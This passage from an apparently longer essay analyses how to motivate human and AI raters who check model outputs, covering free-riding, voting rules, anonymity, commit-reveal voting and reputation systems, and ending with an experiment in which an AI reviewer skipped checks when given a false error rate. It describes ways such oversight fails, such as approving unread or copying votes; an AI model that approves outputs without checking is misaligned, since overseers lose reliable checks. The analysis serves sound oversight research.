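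In another possible equilibrium, all three raters check everything. If two raters always check, exactly one of them finds the fault in 32% of bad outputs, and the third rater's vote then decides the outcome. At a penalty of $5,000, the third rater's check is worth 0.32 × $20 = $6.40, which is more than it costs. When all three check, 10.4% of bad outputs get through, slightly fewer than the 12.5% for three raters with a veto, who have more reason to rely on each other.

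A majority panel's performance therefore depends on how often its members expect each other to check. With a $5,000 penalty, a rater who thinks that each colleague checks less than about 18% of outputs will stop checking. Colleagues who notice may then stop too, and a higher penalty will not make them start again if each is sure that the others approve everything.

### Scoring each rater separately

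Individual scoring removes both results. Each rater pays the penalty exactly when they approve a bad output, whatever the panel decides. The value of a check is again *p* × *d* × *a* × *F*, so a penalty of $1,250 is enough at any panel size and under either voting rule.

The organisation can then choose the panel's size by comparing the harm another check would prevent with the cost of the check. With a veto, a second rater's check prevents an average of $8 of harm and costs $5. A third prevents only $1.60, so two raters are enough. If a wrong approval does $10,000 of harm, the third check prevents $16 and the fourth $3.20, so the best panel has three raters. Extra checks prevent less harm than this if the raters tend to miss the same faults.

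To score raters individually, the organisation must record each rater's vote, though it need not show the votes to the panel. It must also identify raters who wrongly approved outputs that the panel blocked. If it relies on accidents and complaints, it will never find these errors, because a blocked output does no harm. Under a veto rule, a rater who missed a fault would then go unpenalised whenever a colleague caught it, which fully restores the incentive to leave the checking to others.

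The organisation can solve this by using each confirmed rejection to score everyone who voted on the same output. If a colleague always checks, this also raises the chance of exposing a rater's wrong approval from 10% to 82%, and a penalty of about $152 is enough to make checking worthwhile. If the colleague never checks, the chance stays at 10%, so only a penalty above $1,250 makes checking worthwhile whatever the colleague does.

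### How large should a committee be?

Economists reached many of these results by studying juries and expert committees. The traditional argument for large committees is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member has independent information that is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger committee. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, questions American judges' use of the theorem to hold that juries of six are inferior to juries of twelve. The theorem takes each juror's information as given, but jurors in a larger jury have less reason to pay attention in court.

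Bag, Levine and Spencer's (2005) note on Mukhopadhaya's article works through the model with numbers. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, a correct verdict is worth 1 to every juror, and paying attention reduces a juror's payoff by 0.1. A juror who pays attention forms the right opinion 75% of the time. Jurors who don't pay attention abstain, and a coin toss settles ties.

A lone juror gains 0.25 by paying attention, so they always do, and they are right 75% of the time. With two jurors, one juror's attention helps only if the other isn't paying attention. If both pay attention, they either agree, so one would have been enough, or disagree, and a coin toss decides the verdict. Each juror therefore pays attention only 60% of the time, and the jury is right 71% of the time. Bag and colleagues find that accuracy keeps falling as the jury grows to twelve, the largest size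 they consider.

Mukhopadhaya's own version gives a different answer, with accuracy peaking at three jurors. It assumes that a jury gets no benefit if nobody pays attention, although guessing would be right half the time, so jurors have more to fear from inattention. Bag and colleagues' assumption suits raters better, because a panel that approves everything unread is right 95% of the time. Once Bag and colleagues subtract the effort of paying attention, a single juror does best under both assumptions.

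Both versions assume that all jurors behave alike. Bag and colleagues point out that some jurors may do all the work while the others do nothing, with everyone expecting this. Adding another idle juror then leaves accuracy unchanged. The same can happen on a rating panel with a veto and a $5,000 penalty. If two raters act as they would in a panel of two, the others have no reason to check, and 6.3% of bad outputs get through whatever the panel's size. Free-riding is therefore a good reason to doubt that a large panel will do better than a small one, but it doesn't always make the large panel worse.

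### Which voting rule?

In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004), the designer chooses both the committee's size and its voting rule. A rule that requires near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. This holds regardless of the cost of information or the members' preferences. An earlier version, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (Persico, 2000), reports that the results still hold when members differ.

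Under a unanimity rule, a member's vote for a good change is more likely to matter when the other members are accurate. Suppose a committee of five must agree unanimously to make a good change. If each member recognises that it is good 60% of the time, the other four all vote for it only 13% of the time, so the fifth member's information rarely matters. If each recognises it 95% of the time, that figure rises to 81%. Giving each rater on a panel a veto creates the same rule if outputs are blocked by default. This suits raters who seldom reject good outputs, but raters who often reject them would block many and learn that their own approval seldom decides the outcome.

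Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, let the designer use any rule, including one that sometimes ignores the evidence. They first ask when the designer can simply make the best decision the reports support. Under that rule, every member will pay for information only if the last member's contribution is worth at least as much to that member as it costs. The veto panel does not meet this condition at a penalty of $5,000, because once one rater always checks, a second check is worth only $4 to the rater who makes it.

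The designer can sometimes get more members to gather information by making worse use of their reports. Suppose a member is tempted to report "guilty" without listening, because the others' reports usually settle the case. The designer can convict on slightly weaker evidence some of the time, so that a careless "guilty" is more likely to convict an innocent person. Gerardi and Yariv prove that some such distortion improves the decision overall when gathering information takes little effort and more members are available than can be motivated by the rule that makes the best use of the reports. If each member's information is very accurate, the designer should distort the decision when the reports are almost evenly divided, because this seldom happens.

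The number of members worth having is still limited. In one example, where information is right 85% of the time, the best committee has three members, with no distortion, however many more are available. Size can also affect incentives irregularly. With other figures, the designer can motivate six or seven members but not five.

An organisation would find such a rule hard to follow. Once the votes are in, it has good reason to use all the information they contain, and raters who expect this won't believe it will follow the rule. A company would also struggle to explain why it released a medical answer after its raters found a fault in it. The distortion is necessary only because the designer can't see who gathered information. If the designer could see this, Gerardi and Yariv note, it could threaten to decide against the evidence whenever anyone shirked. A large enough committee would then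 gather information, and the designer would never have to carry out the threat.

### Paying the committee by its margin

In *Appointed learning for the common good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada keep majority rule but change how members are paid. Each member's pay depends only on the vote margin, so the organisation can set it without knowing the correct answer or how any individual voted. If perfect information is available at a finite cost, a large enough reward for unanimous decisions makes it an equilibrium for every member to become fully informed.

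The smallest committee that works here has three members. A committee of one is always unanimous, so the reward cannot motivate its only member, and a majority rule without ties needs an odd number of members. Three is also the best size in this case, because additional members only duplicate what the others already know.

If the reward for unanimity is too small, there can be a second, worse equilibrium. In an example with five members, all of them may become fully informed, or all may settle for information that is right about 74% of the time. A larger reward removes the worse outcome. With at least seven members, the organisation can instead combine a small reward with a fine for every member when the vote is close. Members who behave as the theory predicts never pay the fine.

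The proof assumes that members who have learned nothing vote at random, but raters are likely to violate this assumption. It rules out a committee that learns nothing and always votes the same way. The three economists call that outcome implausible and argue that collusion is difficult. Their argument is reasonable in their model, where both options are equally likely to be right and ignorant members have no obvious way to agree. But raters of a good model can all approve its outputs without reading them, as they can under other kinds of agreement pay. The three raters in the example would then be unanimous every time, compared with 97.6% of the time if they all checked.

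### Why the recommendations differ

The papers disagree partly because they give the designer different powers. Persico allows only rules that count votes against a threshold, and the best of these uses the members' information efficiently. Gerardi and Yariv consider rules that Persico leaves out, which is why they find that inefficiency can be useful. Mukhopadhaya's jurors receive no pay for being informed, so the remedy is a small jury. In *Appointed learning for the common good*, the designer can pay each member of a larger committee to work, and limits the committee's size to reduce duplicated effort.

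None of the four considers an organisation that can establish the truth about some decisions and penalise individual members for their votes. *Appointed learning for the common good* deliberately excludes this because the truth may come too late, members may worry about how their votes affect their careers, and scoring individual votes can punish someone who worked hard but received misleading information. The last objection applies to raters too, but it is hardly a reason to prefer shared liability, which also penalises them for faults their colleagues missed.

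The results change again if members want different things. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that a more polarised committee gathers more information under a given voting rule. The best committee requires unanimity and has one decisive member with a moderate bias towards one decision. The other members, whose preferences are extremely opposed to that member's, provide information. A company might imitate this by pairing a product manager who wants to release a model with security specialists who are inclined to block it. But most hired raters have no strong feelings about an output, so there is little polarisation to use.

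Evidence may also come from outside the panel, often from the developer whose model is under review. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025), a lobbyist who always wants approval can run a public test before the committee decides. The best arrangement gives the whole decision to the member who demands the most certainty. The lobbyist knows this member would otherwise investigate, so the lobbyist provides enough evidence to make that unnecessary. No other voting rule leads the committee to approve more good policies or fewer bad ones, or requires less effort from the members.

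Akkar also explains why earlier authors came to opposite conclusions about unanimity. In Persico's model, members must find their own information, and demanding rules often discourage them from doing so. In Alonso and Câmara's model, members can only listen to an outsider, who has to work harder to persuade all of them. Akkar includes both sources of information and finds that one demanding member does at least as well as any committee. However, the outsider in Akkar's model, a lobbyist, must commit to a test in advance and publish the result whatever it is. A developer who can run ten tests and publish only the best result would be much less useful to a lone reviewer.

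A larger panel may also be worth having as protection against bribery. *A Capture Theory of Committees* considers an interested party who can bribe the members. When information is costly, only one member becomes informed, but it is still best to include uninformed members because they make the committee more expensive to bribe. An organisation that fears collusion between raters and developers might therefore keep members who do no checking, but it should count them as protection against bribes, not as additional checks.

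### People who check in pairs

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. Several experiments have looked for it among people who monitor automated systems, which is close to what raters do. In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, for example, 36 participants handled three tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant. One task was to monitor and cross-check a highly reliable automated process, so checking took time away from other work and usually revealed nothing.

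In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found that participants who shared monitoring with someone else cross-checked the automation significantly less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller among those who expected feedback on their own performance.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that compared people working alone with two kinds of pairs. Some pairs knew that only the team's performance would count, which resembles shared liability, while others expected individual feedback afterwards. Members of the pairs judged only as a team made significantly fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, these pairs did no better than one person.

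A 25% drop doesn't fully explain that last result. If each partner finds a quarter fewer failures and their misses are independent, the pair should still find more than one person working alone, unless that person finds more than about 89% of failures. Perhaps the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

Participants who expected individual feedback worked about as hard as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than individuals did. This is the best evidence here that a second check can help. It also supports scoring raters individually, although the feedback was only information about performance, with no $1,250 penalty. People may care about being seen to do badly even without a penalty.

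*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) tested whether people also relax when their partner is a machine. In the experiment, 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. In one condition, they worked alone. In the other, an industrial robot appeared to inspect the boards first and mark the defects in red. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person looked and for how long.

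The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of 80 images and missed five in the last. Participants who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. The researchers suggest that people paired with the robot still carried out the search but paid less attention. They had expected these people to search less.

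If they are right, records of time spent and evidence opened can miss a serious loss of attention. But the study could not measure attention directly, and it tested each person on only five defects that the robot missed. Excessive trust, rather than free-riding, may also explain the result. Participants may have relaxed because the robot had made no mistakes until then, whether or not they felt they shared responsibility with it.

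The second check was still useful, because participants found about two-thirds of the defects that the robot had missed. If a first rater misses 20% of bad outputs and a second finds 66% of those, about 7% of bad outputs get past both. That would fall to 3% if the second rater found 84%, as people did when working alone. If each bad output that gets through does $1,000 of harm, the less attentive check is worth $6.60 per output, which just covers its cost.

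Not every experiment has found loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2020 study by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people put cotton balls into gift bags, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They filled as many bags and made as few mistakes in a team as alone. Unlike filling bags, however, a check that finds nothing leaves no visible result to count. *Lean back or lean in?* also reports that earlier research found more loafing when nobody could evaluate each person's work, the task seemed to have little value, a partner performed well or contributions duplicated each other. A rater who reviews a good model's outputs after a careful colleague may face all four conditions.

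### Reviewing in turn or at the same time

Raters can review an output at the same time, without knowing each other's votes, or one after another. Sequential review saves work because the second rater doesn't have to review outputs the first has blocked. At an error rate of 5%, a diligent first rater blocks 4% of outputs, which saves only 20 cents an output. If 30% of outputs were bad, the saving would be $1.20. According to Gerardi and Yariv, Gershkov and Szentes extend this idea by having members consulted one at a time and working out when to stop.

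Sequential review achieves this saving but weakens the second rater's incentive to check. After a diligent first rater has removed most of the bad outputs, only about 1% of the remainder are bad. The second check is still worth $8.33 to the organisation, but a $1,250 penalty no longer makes it worthwhile for the rater. Under individual scoring, the penalty would have to be about $6,000. Sequential review therefore brings back much of the problem that individual scoring solves when raters work at the same time.

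People seem to check less when the person before them is careful. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, which *Lean back or lean in?* also describes, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person could see that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

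The first rater can free-ride too. Suppose both raters share liability at $5,000, and the first is confident that the second will check everything. The first rater's check is then worth only $4, because the second will catch most faults anyway. It is rational for the first rater to pass everything on unread, so only the second rater would check the outputs.

An organisation can keep the second rater alert by returning the outputs that the first rater blocked to the queue, unmarked. For every 1,000 outputs, this adds 40 bad ones and $200 in checking costs. The second rater again faces an error rate of 5%, and the organisation already knows which outputs are bad in most cases, so it needs a penalty of only about $152. The blocked outputs serve as planted errors. But the first rater has already found these errors, so a second rater who catches them may still miss harder ones.

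## Anonymity and the visibility of votes

To score raters individually, the organisation has to know how each one voted, but nobody else does. People tend to work harder when others can identify what they contributed. But raters whose votes are visible may copy each other, vote to look competent, or avoid rejecting the work of someone who could harm them.

### Four audiences for a vote

A rater is anonymous to anyone who cannot tell which votes the rater cast. A rater may be anonymous to the organisation that pays the raters, fellow raters, the author of the output (usually the model's developer) or the public, and sometimes to only some of them. Many scientific journals, for instance, hide reviewers' names from authors and readers, but the editor knows who wrote each review.

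If the organisation itself cannot link votes to raters, it cannot score them individually, so it can't fine a rater for approving a bad output, pay one for catching a planted error or dismiss one for a bad record. Planted errors would still show how many faults raters catch on average, but the organisation could only pay everyone the same or make them share liability for the panel's decision, which encourages free-riding.

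An organisation that wants to protect its raters' identities can give each one a permanent account number. It may then know that rater 417 has missed six planted errors without knowing who rater 417 is. It can still impose penalties, but they can't exceed what the rater would lose by abandoning the account, such as unpaid earnings, a deposit and future work.

If the account number changed with every output, raters could not build up a record, and each vote would need its own deposit. A full-time rater in the example votes on about 1,000 outputs a month, so if audits took a month, the rater would have about $1.25 million tied up in deposits of $1,250 each.

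An organisation that hides votes from fellow raters, authors or the public can still apply all of these penalties privately. But the panel's decision sometimes reveals the votes. If a single rejection blocks an output, anyone who learns that the panel approved it also learns that every member voted for it.

### Identifiable people work harder

Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) named social loafing in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, which found that people clapped and shouted with much less effort in groups than alone, even after allowing for poor coordination. In a 1981 experiment described in Shepperd (1993), *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, they tested whether people loaf because nobody can tell what they contributed. Participants wore blindfolds and headsets in a soundproof room and always shouted alone, but sometimes believed that one or five others were shouting with them.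 They shouted less when they thought they were in a group. When the psychologists then gave them individual microphones and told them that their own loudness could always be identified, they shouted equally loudly in every condition.

In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, which means that a typical group member makes less effort than about two-thirds of people working alone. Whether anyone could evaluate individual contributions was among the strongest influences on the size of the effect.

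Unlike the volume of a shout, a vote does not directly measure effort. A 1985 experiment by Harkins and Jackson, which Shepperd also describes, suggests that this difference matters. Participants listed as many uses as they could for an object. Some believed the experimenters could identify their lists, and some believed everybody had the same object, so their lists could be compared. Being identifiable increased effort only when participants expected a comparison. By the same logic, putting raters' names on their votes will probably achieve little if nobody ever finds out which votes were right.

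People may also work harder if they can judge their own performance. In a 1987 experiment by Szymanski and Harkins, some participants knew that the experimenter could not evaluate them but expected to learn how well earlier participants had done on average. They produced more than anonymous participants who did not expect to learn this. An organisation that cannot link votes to raters could therefore show raters their own results on planted errors, along with the average, without keeping a copy.

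Letting raters see how hard their colleagues work is riskier. In 1983, Norbert Kerr had people pump air towards a target. They made less effort with a capable partner, whether that partner worked hard or visibly left the work to them. Seeing someone else slack made no difference when each person worked separately, so people apparently objected to being exploited rather than simply imitating a lazy colleague. A rater who sees colleagues approving everything may therefore check less under shared liability but carry on checking under individual scoring.

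### Voting to look competent

Visible votes can also make raters less willing to use what their colleagues know. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) analyses a committee of two that keeps the status quo unless both members vote to change it. Able members know the right decision, while less able ones have a hint that is right more often than not. Before voting, the members tell each other what they think and how good their information is. The right answer later becomes known, but members care only about whether their employer thinks they are able.

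Both members share what they know and follow whoever is better informed if the employer sees only the final decision, but neither admits to having poor information if the employer sees everything. A less able member also sticks to their first opinion after hearing a convincing objection, because an able member would never need to change their mind.

Suppose each member is able with probability *q*, and a less able member's hint is right with probability *σ*. Under secrecy, the committee makes a mistake with probability

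(1 − *q*)² × (1 − *σ*),

whichever decision is right. If everything is visible, it wrongly changes the status quo with probability (1 − *q*)² × (1 − *σ*)² and wrongly keeps it with probability 1 − (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *σ*)². If half of members are able and the others' hints are right 60% of the time, secrecy gives a 10% chance of either mistake. Full visibility gives a 4% chance of a wrong change and a 36% chance of wrongly keeping things as they are.

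On a rating panel where any member can block an output, blocking is the status quo. Visible votes would then reduce wrong approvals but greatly increase false rejections. An organisation might accept this trade-off for a command that could wipe a database, but probably not for ordinary outputs, most of which are good.

Fehrler and Hughes tested the model in a laboratory. As predicted, groups made more wrong decisions when both discussion and votes were visible than under secrecy, although participants were more honest in discussion than the theory predicted. Error rates were about as high when the votes were published but the discussion stayed private, even though the theory predicted that this would do no harm. A company that publishes its raters' votes therefore can't count on private discussion to keep the votes honest.

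In Levy's *Decision making in committees* (2005), secrecy favours the status quo, whereas in Fehrler and Hughes's model visibility does. When outsiders cannot see individual votes in Levy's model, they judge members by the group's decision, and members follow existing biases. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often. An important difference between the models is that Levy's members cannot talk to each other before voting. Levy's *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (2007) also discusses the danger that people hide their private views when they must vote in public.

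Bauke Visser and Otto Swank showed in 2007 that committee members who care about their reputations may present a united front, since open disagreement suggests that somebody is badly informed. A rating panel with this concern might hide the disagreements that the organisation needs to investigate. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2016), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, find that public voting restrains the biases of competent members, while secret voting restrains those of incompetent members. In their model, public voting leads to better decisions when biases are large, and secret voting leads to better decisions when biases are small.

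This research doesn't settle whether raters should vote in secret, because it usually takes members' information as given. Fehrler and Hughes acknowledge that effort plays no role in such models, whereas in older models of reputation an employer who sees more gets more work out of people. The loafing experiments measure effort, but they can't show whether people ignore a colleague's evidence, because participants shouting into a microphone have none to consider. Direct penalties also weaken the motive to look competent. In the example, a rater who sticks to an approval after a colleague has proved the output bad faces a 10% chance of a $1,250 penalty, an expected loss of $125, so refusing to back down makes sense only if looking sure of oneself is worth more than $125 to the rater.

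### Fear of retaliation

A rater may also approve a bad output because rejecting it would anger someone. Suppose the developer can see who rejected its outputs, and a rater expects each rejection to cost them *L* in lost future work. A check now saves the rater *a* × *F* when it finds a fault, but acting on the fault costs *L*. The smallest effective penalty becomes

*F* = (*c* / (*p* × *d*) + *L*) / *a*.

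If *L* is $50, the penalty rises from $1,250 to $1,750. If the organisation leaves the penalty at $1,250 and *L* is more than $125, the rater is better off approving an output even after finding a fault in it, so making checks cheaper would not help.

Hiding raters' names from the developer reduces *L* to zero if the developer cannot guess who they are. The organisation can still score each rater individually. Hiding names also makes bribery harder, because a developer who pays for an approval cannot tell whether a particular rater gave it, unless the panel's decision reveals the votes. Raters who agree to approve everything also find it harder to punish someone who breaks the agreement if they never see each other's votes.

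Some fear of blame may be useful, though. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) model committee members who worry that interested observers will blame them for an unfavourable vote. They find that this pressure can improve the group's decision, so an organisation may prefer public votes when members fear blame too little and secret votes when they fear it too much. For raters, the direction of the pressure depends on who sees the votes. Developers will mostly blame them for rejections, while the public is more likely to blame them for approving something harmful. Publishing votes after an accident could therefore make raters more careful, but could also lead them to reject anything that looks doubtful.

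### Copying earlier votes

Raters who can see votes as they come in can wait for a colleague to vote and then copy the vote. In the example, a rater who copies a diligent colleague is right 99% of the time and catches 80% of planted errors, as the colleague does. Both expect to pay $1.25 per output in penalties, but the copier avoids the $5 cost of checking. The penalty would have to be about $6,000 for the copier to gain by checking too, the same as for the second rater in a sequential review.

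Audits and planted errors cannot expose this kind of copying, because the copied votes are as accurate as the originals. The organisation might notice only that one rater always votes late and never opens the evidence. It also pays for checks that nobody makes. If two members of a three-member panel copy the third, 20% of bad outputs get through, compared with 10.4% if all three check and the majority decides. The copying panel's votes always agree, which looks more reassuring than the occasional disagreements of a panel whose members all check.

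The remedy is to keep the votes and results hidden until every rater has voted. An organisation that the raters trust can hide the votes in its own database. Where no organisation has that trust, as on a public blockchain, raters can use a commit–reveal protocol. Each rater combines their vote with a long random number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two. When all the fingerprints are in, the raters reveal their votes and numbers, and anybody can check that these match the fingerprints. Without the random number, others could compute the fingerprints of the two possible votes and see which one the rater had published.

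Under commit–reveal voting, raters can still message each other privately before they commit. Someone who sees the other votes and regrets their own may also refuse to reveal it, so the penalty for withholding a vote must be at least as large as the penalty for a wrong one. Raters who know that their names will eventually appear beside their votes still have a reason to vote in whatever way makes them look good. An organisation can avoid this by telling the panel afterwards which faults its members found and missed, without naming anybody.

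### Anonymous auditors with a lasting record

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines hidden votes with a permanent record for each rater. Its system audits the written reasoning of language models by splitting it into segments and sending each one to several auditors, who may be programs, other language models or people. The paper calls the auditors "anonymous seats", but each human seat has a reputation score and the auditor behind it can lose money, so these auditors have lasting identities even though their names are hidden.

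After each vote, the auditor's reputation *r* becomes

(1 − *γ*) × *r* + *γ* if the vote was right, or (1 − *γ*) × *r* if it was wrong,

where *γ* sets how quickly the score changes. A correct vote earns a reward. A wrong one may bring a penalty, and the chance of this is higher for auditors with a poor reputation. In one worked example, the reward is 6, the penalty is 8 and the chance of a penalty after a wrong vote is at most 50%. An honest person who is wrong 30% of the time then earns at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 a segment. A malicious auditor who is always wrong loses up to 4.

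Huang, Tan and colleagues identify two kinds of free-rider. Some approve everything, which works because the researchers put the share of correct segments at 70–85%. Others wait and copy early votes, which commit–reveal voting is meant to prevent. The researchers expect approving everything to be profitable until the auditor's reputation collapses, but their formula doesn't support this. An auditor who approves everything is right 70–85% of the time and so earns between 3 and 4.5 a segment under the same worst-case assumption, at least as much as the honest auditor, for no work. Their reputation would settle at the share of their votes that are right, so it would be at least as good as the honest auditor's.

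The proposed remedy is to plant errors at three levels of difficulty and look for auditors whose approval rate hardly changes between them. Planting errors only to lower the free-rider's score would require many of them. If 85% of ordinary segments are correct, about 18% of the work would have to be planted errors before an honest auditor earned as much as the free-rider, and more to compensate for the honest auditor's effort.

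The experiments in *TRUST* mostly test things other than hidden votes and unchecked approval. In one, the researchers flipped between 5% and 20% of the votes. At 20%, the system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 63.4%, while that of ordinary majority voting by language models fell from 68.7% to 61.4%, so the system's lead shrank from 3.7 percentage points to 2. Flipped votes are a poor imitation of unchecked approval, which causes mistakes only on bad segments. A simulation of earnings includes honest auditors, malicious ones and random guessers, but not people who approve everything. In a small trial with 15 doctoral students and ten mathematics problems, a mixed panel of people, language models and programs did better than people alone, but the trial did not compare hidden votes with visible ones. *TRUST* also warns that free-riders could nearly double the share of bad segments approved, and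 claims that planted errors and hidden votes would stop them, but both statements come from a discussion of possible problems and solutions, not from these tests.

One suggestion for speeding up the system, assigning more auditors than necessary and counting only the first votes to arrive, could make free-riding worse. Suppose an organisation asks five raters and counts the first three votes. If two of the five approve everything without reading it, their votes will always be among the first three and form a majority, so every bad output will get through. If the organisation waited for all five votes, the other three raters could block about half the bad outputs.

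### Starting again under a new name

A lasting record deters a rater only if they cannot abandon it. If the organisation in the example relies on dismissal, a rater who approves every output approves 200 on average before losing their account. At $6.25 and 40 seconds an output, they earn $1,250 in a little over two hours. If they can then open a new account for free, they lose almost nothing by being dismissed.

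If each account required a deposit of $1,250, forfeited on dismissal, approving everything would earn nothing on average, while a diligent rater would still earn the equivalent of $30 an hour. *TRUST* similarly has auditors put money at risk. Many raters could not afford the deposit, and building it up from withheld pay would leave a weaker penalty during the first few days. The organisation could instead verify each rater's identity when they join and let only the payroll department see it, so that raters stay anonymous to developers and colleagues.

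### Lasting credits for peer reviewers

Academic peer review shows how a lasting record might work when reviewers are anonymous to authors but not to organisers. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, argues that machine-learning conferences rely too much on polite requests to reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main programme in 2025. Careless reviewers face almost no consequences unless their behaviour is extreme. In 2025, the CVPR conference rejected 19 otherwise accepted papers because reviewers connected with them had abandoned their duties or written very poor reviews. Zhong considers this penalty too harsh for ordinary carelessness.

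The alternative is a system of points that reviewers would carry from one conference to the next. A standard review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer three more. Reviewers could spend five points to decline an assignment or 100 for free registration. Authors might deposit ten points with each paper and lose them if the paper was clearly not ready. Zhong chose these values only as illustrations.

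Organisers could also deduct points for a bad review if the authors complained, almost all the other reviewers agreed and the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, confirmed the complaint. The reviewer could appeal. Reviewers could not sell or give away their points, because the points would then no longer show who had done the work.

A reviewer earns the point for a standard review just by finishing it. A better review helps the reviewer only by making a bonus more likely or a deduction less likely, and both depend on other people reading the review carefully. The other reviewers have little reason to do this unless they also earn points for it, which Zhong suggests.

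Critics could also object that authors will use complaints to punish honest criticism. Hiding reviewers' names does not prevent this, because authors can complain about anonymous reviews. Kim, Lee and Lee proposed in 2025 that authors should rate a review after reading only its summary and the paper's strengths, before seeing the weaknesses. Zhong replies that a review's quality depends largely on whether its criticisms are sound, and that reviewers could win good ratings with inflated praise. Zhong would instead require agreement from the other reviewers and the area chair. Zhong accepts that some deductions would still be unfair, because losing a few points does little harm.

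Another objection is that researchers with more free time could earn more points and use them to avoid duties, though Zhong answers that they would have done extra work first. Points might also lose value as more circulate, so organisers might have to make them expire. Newcomers would receive some starting points and a period of lighter penalties. That is reasonable for academics, who can't easily abandon the name on their publications, but on a platform with anonymous accounts it would reward raters for opening new accounts.

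Zhong acknowledges the lack of experimental data as a limitation. As a first step, Zhong recommends that conferences use points only to allocate benefits they already offer, such as free registration, so that they can compare the results with their earlier records.

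## AI raters, and human raters who hand the work to AI

Fines, bonuses and reputations work on people because people want money and standing. An AI rater can have incentives in a more limited sense that doesn't require it to want anything. During training, a developer scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. A prompt can also state the costs of a check and a mistake, and how often outputs are bad, and a model may act on those figures as it would on any other instruction.

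AI raters avoid some of the problems with human raters. A developer can subtract any number of points from a model's score, whereas a human rater may be unable to pay a large fine or may quit after an unlucky month. An AI rater also gains nothing for itself by skipping a check, since the organisation pays for the computation. But people choose the training rewards and write the prompts, and a mistake in either can produce unchecked approvals as reliably as paying human raters a fixed fee does.

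### An AI reviewer with priced checks

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how an AI reviewer responds to stated costs and error rates. Each task was a financial brief with nine figures: the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for one quarter. The companies filed their accounts after the models' training data was collected, so the models could not have memorized the figures. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. The number of lookups measured the reviewer's effort directly, which is rarely possible with people.

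In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client counted as 10 hours. A full check counted as 27 minutes and saved 600 minutes if the draft contained an error, so it was worthwhile when more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The table compares the reviewer's choices with the expected number of minutes lost under each option. Those expected losses are based on separate trials with a fixed number of lookups, in which the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine.

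| Error rate | No lookups | One lookup | Nine lookups | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 11.2 | 27 | Checked nothing in three reviews out of four |
| 5% | 30 | 23.4 | 27 | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
| 10% | 60 | 43.8 | 27 | Checked every line in every review |

The reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of the reviews, and it switched between the two near the break-even rate. It often wrote out the comparison before deciding. It seldom tried a partial check, although a single lookup would have saved a little time at a rate of 2% and about four minutes over a full check at 5%.

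Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, and told it that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate for the same drafts, it checked far more and no wrong figure got through. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of harm.

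The reviewer made a sensible choice given what it had been told, because at an error rate of 3% a full check takes 27 minutes and prevents only 18 minutes of expected harm. It also remained good at checking. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when it had not looked up such a line.

Warning the reviewer made little difference. In a third set of reviews, Lijo again gave the rate as 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. Of the briefs, 17.5% were sent out with an error, which is hardly distinguishable from 22.5% with only 40 drafts. In 26 of these reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites similar findings by other researchers that AI judges stayed close to an earlier score when told to disregard it, and that removing misleading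 information from a code review worked better than warning about it.

An organisation that is unsure of its model's error rate should therefore probably leave the rate out of the prompt. In 20 further reviews where the prompt did not describe the drafter's record, the reviewer checked every line of every draft. This default is safer but can be wasteful. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote those drafts, and it made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Using Haiku to write and Sonnet to review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write alone, took 3.2 times as long and prevented no errors.

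The experiment is small, and one independent researcher ran all of it on a personal subscription. It tested a single reviewer, and all the models came from the same company. The errors that Lijo analysed were planted, and some were easier to catch than others. The reviewer caught 89% of errors in which the planted figure belonged to another company in the same brief, and so appeared twice, but only 44–67% of the other kinds. Lijo recorded the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main run, but in the project's own repository rather than an outside registry. Most importantly, the prompt stated the costs, and a model that isn't told them may decide how much to check in some other way.

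### How long a careful rater should look

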